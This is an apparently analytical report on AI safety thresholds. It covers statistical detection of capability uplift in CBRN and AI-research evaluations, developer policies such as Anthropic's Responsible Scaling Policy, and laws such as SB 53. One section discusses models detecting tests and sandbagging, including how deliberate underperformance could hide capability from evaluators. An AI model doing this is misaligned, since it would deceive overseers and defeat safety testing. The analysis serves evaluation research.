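Weak elicitation is probably the more serious problem for a safety threshold. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out what a model can do, for instance by refining prompts, supplying tools or allowing several attempts. McCaslin and colleagues cite 2023 work by Davidson and others, which found that single techniques of this kind could raise a model's benchmark performance to rival that of significantly larger models. A determined attacker may put more effort into elicitation than an evaluator who is short of time.

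In an invented model report in the STREAM standard, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Extra supporting software raises the score to 52.6%. Adding more computing resources and taking the best of five attempts raises it further, to 63.7%. The total gain is over 16 points, about three times the margin of error, and testing only under standard conditions would not have revealed it.

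Real reports often make such shifts hard to measure. McCaslin and colleagues found that many give too little detail about how developers ran their tests. Developers also change the tests. When evaluating o3, OpenAI made the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a benchmark on laboratory protocols, open-ended so that the test would be harder and more realistic. This was a reasonable improvement, but it means that scores on the new version can't be compared with scores on the old one.

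A fixed error matters less if it affects both sides of a comparison equally, but that is difficult to ensure. A developer that has spent months learning how to prompt its old model and only a week on the new one will underestimate the improvement. In an uplift study, volunteers who have never used the model may get less from it than experienced users would, and a two-day study cannot show what someone could learn from the model in two months.

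A model may also detect that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. This is worse than random error because it could hide the capabilities the test is meant to find. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend treating a model as intolerable if it can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety. They argue that if a model can reliably tell a test from real use, measuring its dangerous capabilities becomes extremely difficult or impossible.

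### What developers should report

An outsider can judge a test's resolution only if the developer publishes enough detail. McCaslin and colleagues drew up the STREAM standard for this purpose after consulting 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria include reporting the number of questions, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty such as a confidence interval. Developers should also describe how they elicited the model's abilities and give results under other conditions, or say that they did not test any. If they compare the model with people, they should report the uncertainty in the human scores.

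Under the standard, developers should also state which scores would count as strong evidence that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether they decided this before running the test. This helps keep them from explaining away an awkward gain afterwards.

STREAM has two gaps for judging small gains, though. Developers choose which uncertainty measure to use, so they could report only the variation between runs on the same questions. And none of the 28 criteria covers the smallest gain that the test had a good chance of detecting. Readers can estimate this from the number of questions and the confidence interval, but the developer could state it in one sentence.

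STREAM's first version covers question-and-answer benchmarks and does not claim to be sufficient for uplift studies. It also grades only the reporting, so a developer could score well by describing in full detail a test that is far too insensitive to detect a small gain.

### Is 10% a sensible floor?

Raman and colleagues give 10% as an example of a gain that is detectable but minor. They also use it in a rule for tests that compare volunteers with experts. Under this rule, a model is intolerable if it brings non-experts halfway to expert level and the absolute increase is at least 10%, which they call "greater-than-minimal". They do not derive the figure in either case.

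For some common tests, 10 points is a fair estimate of the smallest gain that can be distinguished from noise. It is one step on a ten-item test. With 100 questions, it is roughly the margin of error on a single score, and on the difference between two similar models that answer the same questions. An uplift study that uses ratings and has about 63 people per group has a good chance of detecting a 10-point gain.

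For other tests, 10 points is too low or too high an estimate of the smallest detectable gain. Two models that answer different sets of 100 questions can easily differ by 10 points by chance, and a pass-fail study needs about 390 people per group to detect a 10-point gain reliably. But a paired comparison on 1,000 questions can detect a gain of about 3 points. If the 10% in the first example is relative, it could mean a gain of only 4 points, which few uplift studies could detect.

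The 10-point floor has a better justification in the halfway rule, one that does not depend on sample size. The floor matters only when experts outscore non-experts by less than 20 points, since half of any larger gap is more than 10. If non-experts score 50% on a test and experts score 60%, the test barely distinguishes them, so closing half the gap is weak evidence of a model's capability.

But the floor works badly on very hard tests. Suppose non-experts never succeed at a task and experts succeed 15% of the time. A model that lifts non-experts to 7.5% brings them halfway to expert level, but the floor would exclude it. Vaccaro and colleagues instead measure uplift as the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it. With a baseline of zero, the ratio is infinite, which they take as a sign that the model needs the highest level of scrutiny. Their approach is safer on a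 task like this.

The 10% figure is therefore best read as a rule of thumb for the smallest gain that medium-sized tests can detect when scores are not near 0% or 100%.

### When a test finds no gain

Suppose a developer adopts a threshold of 10 percentage points and checks it with a pass-fail study of 20 people per group. With pass rates near 50%, a difference must be at least about 31 points to be statistically significant. If the model really adds 10 points, the study has about a 10% chance of finding a significant difference. Even if the model adds 25 points, the study will miss it about two times in three.

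The developer could truthfully announce that it found no significant uplift, but this would be almost no evidence of safety. The small study can also overstate the gain. If the true gain is 10 points, any significant gain it finds will be at least three times too large.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test for results that are not significant. The developer states in advance how large a gain would matter, then has to show that the real gain is smaller. This reverses the burden of proof, so a small sample no longer works in the developer's favour. If a model adds nothing, a pass-fail study needs about 310 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the gain is below 10 percentage points. If the model adds 4 points, the study needs about 860 per group, because the real gain is only 6 points below the limit.

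If a developer can afford only 20 people per group, the smallest gain its study could reliably detect is about 40 points. The developer is therefore not really enforcing a 10-point threshold, even if its policy sets one.

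## How large a gain should count as intolerable?

A threshold above the merely detectable still needs a number. For CBRN weapons, Raman and colleagues offer several, which they call illustrative and provisional. They would treat a model as an intolerable risk if it does any one of these things at any relevant stage of an attack:

- It raises an attacker's probability of success by at least 25 percentage points.
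- It raises the accuracy or completeness of an attack plan, or another key technical quality, by at least 25 points on a scale of 0 to 100.
- On other measures that compare people with experts, it closes half the gap between non-experts and experts, as long as that is a gain of at least 10 points.

Experts have to judge the probability of success, since nobody can test it with real attacks. Raman and colleagues point to Meta's test of its Llama 3 model, in which specialists scored fictitious plans on several qualities, including how likely they were to work.

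The halfway condition depends on the gap between non-expert and expert scores. If non-experts score 40 on a test and experts score 56, half the gap is 8 points, which is below the 10-point floor, so a model that adds 8 points does not count as intolerable. If non-experts score 30 and experts score 60, half the gap is 15 points, and a model that adds 15 does count. The table adds a third hypothetical test, with a very wide gap, and shows the score a non-expert would reach on each test after a 25-point gain.

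| Non-experts | Experts | Half the gap | Smallest gain that counts | Score after a 25-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 56 | 8 points | 10 points | 65, above the experts |
| 30 | 60 | 15 points | 15 points | 55, just below the experts |
| 10 | 90 | 40 points | 40 points | 35, less than a third of the way |

The two kinds of threshold can therefore give very different limits. A flat limit of 25 points would allow a model to lift non-experts above expert level on the first test, while the halfway condition would allow a gain of 39 points on the third. Raman and colleagues reserve the halfway condition for measures other than accuracy and similar measures, so a developer could get the more lenient limit by choosing how to describe its test. A developer that has expert scores would do better to calculate both limits and use the smaller.

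The halfway condition also doesn't work for attackers who are already experts, because they have no gap to close. Raman and colleagues note that baselines differ widely between novices and experts, but they give no separate figure for experts.

### Where the 25 points come from

Raman and colleagues take the number for their "substantial" level from Anthropic. In a footnote, they equate that level with Anthropic's "yellow line" for CBRN weapons, which they describe as a 25% absolute increase in accuracy.

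In the test described in Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, people below expert level answered advanced questions relevant to biological weapons, some with the model and some with Google alone. The early warning signs were an increase in accuracy of more than 25% with the model, or a 25% improvement over Claude 2.1 on either of two sets of questions. Claude 3 met neither threshold. Without its safeguards, it gave people what Anthropic believed was a minor uplift in accuracy and saved them some time, but with safeguards it did neither.

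Anthropic set the 25% threshold "relatively low" because, after talking to experts, it found strict pass-fail criteria difficult to define with confidence. It did not claim that a model becomes dangerous at 25%. A model that crossed the threshold would trigger discussions with specialists and a review of transcripts, to find out whether the risk was real or the threshold had been set too cautiously.

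In a May 2024 post, Anthropic defined separate "red-line" capabilities as those that would present too much risk under its current safety and security practices. For CBRN weapons, according to Raman and colleagues, the red line was bringing a non-expert up to expert level. In a comment below the post, a person who is apparently an Anthropic employee explains that yellow-line tests were easier to run and that any model capable of crossing the red line should cross the yellow one first. If a model crossed the yellow line, Anthropic had to pause training and deployment until it either strengthened its safeguards or showed with new tests that the model was still below the red line.

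Raman and colleagues thus took a number designed to trigger further tests and made it the limit. Under Anthropic's scheme, those tests could clear a model with a 30-point gain, whereas Raman and colleagues treat the gain itself as making the model intolerable unless the developer adequately mitigates the risk. Their choice is cautious, but the number needs a stronger justification if exceeding it can keep a model off the market. A trigger for further tests can be somewhat arbitrary, because a false alarm only leads to a review and a delay.

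Neither Anthropic nor Raman and colleagues derive the 25 points from an estimate of harm. Anthropic conceded that specifying test results in advance, which helps a company resist commercial pressure, may produce "somewhat crude or arbitrary thresholds". Raman and colleagues took the figure from Anthropic, so their use of it is not independent support. The problem persisted with later models. The post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* says that in assessing Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what they meant. It calls two of the thresholds, including the one for the uplift trial, "absurd".

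Raman and colleagues give a reason to be strict about CBRN weapons in general. Physical defences against them often cost more and take longer to build than software patches against cyberattacks, so it may make sense to draw a firm line earlier. This supports a low threshold, but not a specific number. They also recommend stricter thresholds when a developer has considered fewer kinds of harm or when the harm could arrive sooner, and a flat 25-point threshold doesn't adjust for either.

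The best argument for a limit of 25 points is that even a fairly small study can reliably detect a gain that large. A limit that developers can afford to check is better than a stricter one that they only pretend to check. But this argument depends on the cost of studies, so it would be just as strong if the weapons were ten times as deadly.

### Why stop short of expert level?

Raman and colleagues argue that Anthropic's red line comes too late because it leaves no margin of safety below expert level. They offer the halfway condition as an example of how to leave one.

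Whether a threshold at half the gap leaves enough margin depends on how much more attackers could get out of a model than its testers did, for instance by training an open-weights model further. On the test where non-experts score 30 and experts 60, a model that adds 14 points falls just below the threshold. In the STREAM standard's invented example, better elicitation added about 16 points to a model's score. If attackers gained as much from better prompts and tools, the same model would bring them to about 60, the expert level. Underestimating a model in this way is a fairly ordinary error, and it would use up the whole margin, leaving none for an unlucky sample.

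The margin also has to last until the next test. In 2024 Anthropic tested a new model once its training used four times as much computation as the last one tested, and retested its most capable model every three months. A model could improve in between, and progress can be fast enough for this to matter. Newman and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks in 2025, and that Google thought revisions in the next few months might reach the threshold itself. A developer therefore needs to know roughly how many points its models gain between tests before it can say that a 15-point margin is safe.

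### Is tripling the chance of success a small gain?

The 25-point limits apply to absolute gains. A model that raises an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 6% triples that chance, but the gain is only 4 percentage points, far below the limit.

The absolute gain in the chance of success is the right measure for counting harm. If 50 groups attempt an attack and a model raises each group's chance of success from 2% to 6%, the expected number of successes rises from one to three. Raising the chance from 50% to 54% would also add two expected successes, although the relative increase is only 8%. Ratios can also exaggerate a gain, since a rise from one in a million to three in a million triples the chance too but adds almost no expected successes.

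However, by the same arithmetic, a limit of 25 percentage points looks much too high for a probability of success. A model that raised the chance of success from 2% to 26% would stay under the limit, but it would add 12 successful attacks over 50 attempts, and about one over only four. If a successful attack could kill thousands of people, few would call this tolerable, and it is hard to see how the limit leaves a margin of safety.

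A 25-point gain in test accuracy is quite different from a 25-point gain in the probability that an attack succeeds. Someone who answers 65% of questions correctly instead of 40% knows more, but may still have almost no chance of carrying out an attack. Raman and colleagues use the same number for both scales and do not explain why. That limit may be reasonable for test scores, where each point is weak evidence of danger. For probabilities of success, it should be much lower, and should fall as the number of deaths at stake rises.

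Relative gains are still useful as a warning. A low baseline often means the task is hard, so a tripled success rate may show that a model has removed an obstacle that stopped nearly everyone. People may also attempt more attacks once their chances improve, in which case the absolute gain understates the extra harm. But ratios from low baselines are very unstable. With 50 volunteers per group, 2% is one person and 6% is three, so the tripling comes from just two people. Another study might easily show no difference or a reversal.

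### The best estimate or the upper limit?

A developer that has chosen a threshold must decide how to compare an uncertain result with it. Raman and colleagues offer two rules without choosing between them. The developer can check whether the mean gain, its best single estimate, is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of the confidence interval is.

Suppose a study finds a gain of 15 points, plus or minus 14, and the threshold is 25. The best estimate is 15, so the model passes the first rule. The interval runs from 1 to 29, so it fails the second. (Since the interval excludes zero, the gain is also statistically significant, and a developer following the Berkeley rule on small gains would look further in either case.)

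Four times as many volunteers would halve the interval, to plus or minus 7 points. If the estimate stayed at 15, the interval would run from 8 to 22 and the model would pass both rules. But a larger study may also change the estimate. If it rose to 19, the interval would reach 26 and the model would still fail the second rule.

The table shows how often a model with a given true gain would pass each rule if the estimates were normally distributed around that gain.

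| True gain | Best estimate below 25 (±14) | Upper end below 25 (±14) | Upper end below 25 (±7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | over 99% | 84% | over 99% |
| 10 points | 98% | 56% | 99% |
| 25 points | 50% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 30 points | 24% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |

Under the best-estimate rule, a model that adds 30 points, clearly over the limit, would pass about one time in four. A smaller study would make it more likely to pass because the results would vary more, so a developer that suspects its model is dangerous would have a reason to keep the study small. Under the upper-end rule, a model at the threshold has a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the size of the study. However, with the smaller study, a safer model that adds 10 points would fail almost half the time. The developer can fix that by recruiting more people, which is what the rule should encourage.

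Medical researchers use the upper-end approach in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug, perhaps a cheaper or gentler one, is not much worse than the standard drug. The researchers decide in advance how much benefit they are willing to lose. Suppose the standard drug cures 80% of patients and a placebo 60%. By a common convention, the new drug must keep at least half of that 20-point benefit, so it can lose at most 10 points. The new drug passes if the trial shows a loss of 4 points with an interval from 1 to 7, but fails if the interval reaches 12, even if the best estimate is the same.

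The halfway condition for weapons is much like a drug's margin, but it uses the gap between non-experts and experts instead of the drug's benefit. Researchers setting a drug's margin usually know from earlier trials how much the standard drug helps, while no comparable evidence supports the 25-point limit. Cures also matter in themselves, whereas a score on a written plan matters only as an indication of what someone could do.

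Non-inferiority trials also have a known weakness that uplift studies share. If many patients forget to take their pills, both groups do equally badly and the drugs look alike, which helps the new drug pass. Similarly, volunteers who barely use the model will show little uplift, which helps the model pass. The upper-end rule protects against small samples but not against a study that makes the gain look smaller than it is.

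For weapons, the upper-end rule is clearly the better of the two and fits the paper's advice to err on the side of safety, but it is demanding. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan. If scores in such a trial had a standard deviation of 20 points, ten people per group would give an interval of about plus or minus 19 points around the measured gain. To pass a 25-point threshold, the measured gain would have to be below about 6 points, and even a model that added nothing would fail about one time in four.

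A model could fail this rule with a gain too small to detect. If failing meant a breach, the rule would bring back the overly strict threshold that Raman and colleagues reject. Their footnote avoids this by treating an interval that overlaps the threshold as a reason for a larger study. A developer that cannot wait for one can apply stronger safeguards in the meantime.

Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes the company's explanation that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but acted because it could not show that the model was below it. The upper-end rule follows the same logic, though Anthropic judged the evidence as a whole and did not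 apply the rule to a single interval. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* gives a later example, in which Anthropic concluded that its Mythos and Fable 5 models fell short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons but introduced protective measures for that risk anyway.

### Is a "substantial" gain intolerable or only critical?

The paper uses "substantial" inconsistently, which changes where the limit falls. In the CBRN case study, a substantial gain is intolerable, so the limit is 25 points, or half the distance to expert level. If a substantial gain is only "critical", as in one footnote, the intolerable level is somewhere above 25 points, which leaves a smaller margin below expert level. The paper gives no number for this higher level.

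The two readings can be reconciled because the footnote is about keeping models out of sensitive uses. That restriction works for a risk such as leaking private data, but not for weapons, since an attacker can misuse a general-purpose model whatever product it comes in. For CBRN weapons, a separate critical level therefore adds little, and the substantial level can reasonably serve as the intolerable one.

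Raman and colleagues do not make this argument, and the footnote refers to "any" substantial increase, with no exception for weapons. A company whose model showed a 27-point gain could cite the footnote to argue that the model needed only restrictions on use. Raman and colleagues could have ruled out this reading by limiting the footnote to risks that depend on where a model is used.

### Why do 10 points count for deception?

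The paper's threshold for evaluation deception seems harder to reconcile with its tolerance of small gains. Researchers cannot yet reliably detect deception such as sandbagging, so Raman and colleagues suggest measuring an ability that it requires, which is telling a test from real use. A model that guesses will score 50%, and they would treat a score of 60% as intolerable unless there is strong evidence that the model is aligned (that it has the aims its developers intended).

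The 60% limit is 10 points above chance. Elsewhere the paper treats a 10% gain as minor. Applying its halfway condition for weapons to the range between guessing and perfect recognition would put the limit at 75%.

They argue that a model at 60% has a "non-negligible" ability to underperform on tests, including tests of this ability, so many of its other results may be untrustworthy. They therefore want developers to test for this ability often during training, and to stop scaling the model up if it crosses that threshold.

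Suppose a model recognises 20% of situations with certainty and guesses the rest. It will be right 60% of the time, 10 points better than chance, since half of the remaining 80% is 40%. If it deliberately fails every test question it recognises, a true score of 70% on dangerous knowledge would appear as 56%. This would hide 14 points of capability, about as much as the whole safety margin in the earlier example of scores of 30 and 60. The model could do the same on every other test, whereas a 10-point gain in biology knowledge has no such effect on the rest of a developer's evidence.

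But a model could also score 60% if it had only weak evidence in every case about whether it was being tested. It would often mistake real use for a test, so it could not hide its abilities from evaluators without also performing worse for its users. The percentage alone does not distinguish this model from the more dangerous one.

The paper's reason therefore explains why the limit for deception should be stricter than the limit for weapons knowledge. It is also consistent with the rule on small gains, which allows a strict limit where there is a specific argument for one. But it does not establish what the number should be. "Non-negligible" is close to "detectable", and on a test of 100 situations, 60% is roughly the lowest score that can be distinguished from guessing. A test of 1,000 could distinguish a score of about 53% from guessing. Raman and colleagues do not explain why a model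 at 55% would be tolerable, or why the line should not be at 65%.

They have low confidence in the figure and advise regulators to rely mainly on the broader threshold of substantial and persistent deception. More fundamentally, they point out that a model that knows it is being tested could answer these questions at random and keep scoring 50%, however aware it became. The 60% threshold would then detect models that are beginning to recognise tests but not those that have learned to hide that they recognise them.

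## Do developers' policies and laws leave room for small gains?

Nearly all developers' policies and laws leave room for small gains, because they describe the limit in words that a small gain does not satisfy. For help with weapons, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set no figure comparable to the Berkeley paper's 25 points, and neither do the main public rules. Where numbers appear, they usually count deaths or dollars. The clearest exception is Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which is a doubling of the pace of progress. In autumn 2026, the company came close enough to that threshold to show how a numerical limit works in practice.

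### Weapons thresholds at three developers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 keeps the 2024 policy's test, whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, but limits it to known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

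OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, also has two levels. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical one could open unprecedented pathways. OpenAI was still using these levels in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for its Astra model.

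Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions in its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains.

| Weapons threshold | Words that set the size of the effect | Baseline | Figure for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | "significantly help" | None stated | None |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | None |
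| OpenAI, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Tools available in 2021 | None |
| Google DeepMind, first CBRN level (2025 wording) | Uplift that causes "additional expected harm at severe scale" | None in the definition itself | None |

"Functionally substitute" is easier to apply to a small gain than "significantly help". A model that saves a weapons programme a week of reading has not replaced a world-leading specialist, even if a large study detected the saving, but people could disagree about whether it has helped significantly. But "functionally substitute" also sets a very high limit, since a model could do much of a specialist's work and still fall short of CB-2.

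Google DeepMind's wording instead measures uplift by the harm that follows from it. A small improvement in skill might count if many people gained it, or if one extra success could kill thousands. This makes it close to a risk threshold, and it has the same difficulty, since nobody has good estimates of the harm.

Whether a policy counts a small gain depends as much on its baseline as on its adjectives. OpenAI compares each model with the tools of 2021, so a gain of 4 points from one model and 4 more from the next counts as 8. A developer that compared each model only with its predecessor would see two small gains. Anthropic states no baseline for CB-1, so it is free to choose one.

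Anthropic treats CB-1 as reached, and under its current policy it will "maintain or improve" the safeguards it introduced with Claude Opus 4. Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, so the company's strongest models fall somewhere between helping a novice significantly and replacing a leading specialist. The policy does not divide that wide range any further.

### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more exact. The company will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It will also consider it met if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has three conditions:

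- Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. It must be double both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
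- If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate even more.

AI therefore need not account for the whole of the doubling, but the total pace has to double.

Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement. Gains from successive years multiply, so two such years in one bring 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If the pace rises by a factor s, a year brings a 9^s-fold improvement. A pace of 1.5 times the baseline gives 27-fold, and a pace of 1.9 times gives about 65-fold.

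A 1.5-fold speed-up is large enough to matter, since a developer would make 18 months of progress in a year. It does not cross the threshold because Anthropic wants to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve their successors, which then improve theirs faster still. A modest speed-up might come from better programming tools and then level off. This reasoning is fair, but it leaves a large range of acceleration with no consequence. Anthropic partly concedes this in its policy, where it writes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger less demanding safeguards.

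Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These estimates came from informal polls and interviews, so they may be far too high. But even a true twelvefold gain might not double the pace of progress. Suppose half the time needed for an improvement is spent waiting for computers to run experiments. If AI makes the other half 12 times as fast, the total time falls to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54% of what it was, and the pace rises by a factor of only 1.85.

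Anthropic has had trouble defining this threshold. Readers could take version 3.0, from February 2026, to refer to either productivity or capabilities, and Anthropic ruled out productivity in April. In July it addressed a harder case, in which progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, but AI tools doubled it and so kept the total pace unchanged. Under version 3.4 this does not meet the threshold, because the company could reasonably expect the trend to continue without accelerating. AI would still account for half of the progress, and anyone concerned with how much the company depends on AI for its research would want to know that.

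### Has Anthropic crossed it?

The readings rose through 2026. In February, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its case that the risk from automated research was very low. That month, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an older threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling out this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

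Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. That is 0.03 below the limit of 2, a difference well within any plausible error. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

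In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, gave an estimate of at least 1.5. He also cites estimates of about 1.7 from the card for a Haiku model and about 1.9 from METR's later investigation, which included unreleased models. "At least 1.5" is a lower bound, so it is compatible with the higher figures and could not by itself show that the company was below the limit.

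According to The Indian Express, METR estimated in November that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The whole interval is above 1, so the acceleration is detectable beyond reasonable doubt. The best estimate is just below the threshold of a doubling and the upper end is far above it, so a developer could declare the threshold uncrossed if it used the best estimate but not if it used the upper end.

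The baseline could also change the result. If AI had already raised the pace by a tenth before October 2025, 1.9 times that pace would be about 2.1 times the pace without AI. Zinner reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused its speed-up in 2025. That would make the correction small, but even a small correction is enough to raise an estimate of 1.9 to 2.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In an amended share prospectus on 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card concerns one model and the prospectus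 concerns the company's trajectory. The words "observe or expect" in the policy allow for this.

Counting expectations is sensible because benchmark scores show progress after the research behind it has finished, so a company that waited for a measured doubling would act late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that the details would help other developers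 go faster.

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop development. The company plans stronger security, monitoring and alignment work at this level. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following" them alone. It promises to delay development if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises a delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards lag behind theirs. A doubling is therefore a demanding capability threshold, but it is an intolerable-risk threshold in the Seoul sense only in those two cases.

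### Deaths, dollars and "material" risks in law

Legislators have been more willing than developers to set numerical thresholds, but these measure harm rather than capability gains. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as expert-level assistance with a CBRN weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

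The 50-casualty threshold sets how severe the harm must be, but not how likely it must be or how much the model must contribute. A small gain raises both of those questions. Suppose attackers kill 60 people after a model has saved them two days of reading. The harm exceeds the threshold, but lawyers could dispute whether the model contributed materially. The statute excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This provides a rough baseline, though it covers the information a model gives people better than it covers improvements in their speed or reliability.

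SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. The law doesn't set a level of capability above which a model can't be released, so how large a gain counts as intolerable depends on each company's own policy.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages, that a model caused or "materially enabled". Later amendments removed the ban and brought the act close to the Californian model, with its threshold of 50 people. The ban would have set a legal limit on risk, but a court would have had to decide what counted as "unreasonable".

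The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors in its description of CBRN risk, and it sets no number of deaths. Companies that sign it define their own risk tiers for each kind of harm. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be above what the model has reached. Signatories must also allow a safety margin for weak elicitation and other uncertainties. Although companies choose the level themselves, the Code is closer to the Berkeley approach than either American law is, because it requires them to specify a level and keep a distance from it.

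The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a second draft of its voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in January 2025. Its definition of such models comes from a 2023 executive order, since revoked, and refers to "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for non-experts who want CBRN weapons. The guidance does not quantify "substantially" and lets developers decide how much misuse risk they will accept.

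A developer's policy can also define harm by the number of deaths. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under California law but would fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI could not tell from any study of a model's effect on test scores whether the model had raised the risk of an attack on that scale or of one that kills thousands.

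### Can a developer call any gain small?

Critics object that undefined adjectives let developers judge their own case. If a trial showed a gain of 20 points, one company could call this significant help and another could call it modest, and neither would have broken its policy. The same problem arises with words such as "sufficiently", as in OpenAI's requirement that it sufficiently minimise risks before deployment. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment, partly because of how it handles the level of assurance, and expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially for cyberattacks.

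Anthropic's policy uses the word "significantly" at two steps. A model crosses the CB-1 capability threshold if it can "significantly help" people. Once it does, the recommended standard is a strong argument that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. If "significantly" is taken to mean a large effect at both steps, the policy could permit a good deal of risk.

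Anthropic replies that it cannot yet specify precisely in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. When it stopped relying on prespecified tests in October 2024, it argued that these tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative", and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer that month, because the science could not support a precise figure.

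One of Anthropic's early thresholds shows what can go wrong with a firm line. The company's first policy required stronger safeguards once a model could replicate and adapt on its own. Anthropic later decided that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not call for stronger safeguards, and it made the threshold a checkpoint for further testing. A sceptic could reasonably say that the company loosened a rule that was about to bind it. But Raman and colleagues would also want a developer to raise a threshold that it had set too low, provided that it kept looking for the risk.

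The doubling threshold is better evidence than either side's general argument, because it has a number and still requires judgement. Anthropic revised the definition twice in five months, and people with access to its data could not agree whether a factor of 1.97 or 1.9 meant that it had crossed the threshold. Yet METR could calculate those figures, compare them with 2 and announce that the company might be over its own limit. If the policy had said only "significant acceleration", METR could not have done that, and Anthropic could have called a speed-up of 1.9 insignificant far more easily.

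The need for judgement justifies flexibility in how a developer weighs the evidence, but not leaving the threshold undefined. Anthropic could state that it provisionally reads "significantly help" as a gain of a certain size on a certain kind of test, and explain any departures. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz observes that the company has already replaced simple statements with more specific ones in other definitions.

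It is also unclear who should choose the number. Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough, with auditors and standards bodies filling the gap until that happens. An outside body would still need a defensible number, and the survey by Schuett, Choi and colleagues left open what it should be.

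## How large are the gains that studies have measured?

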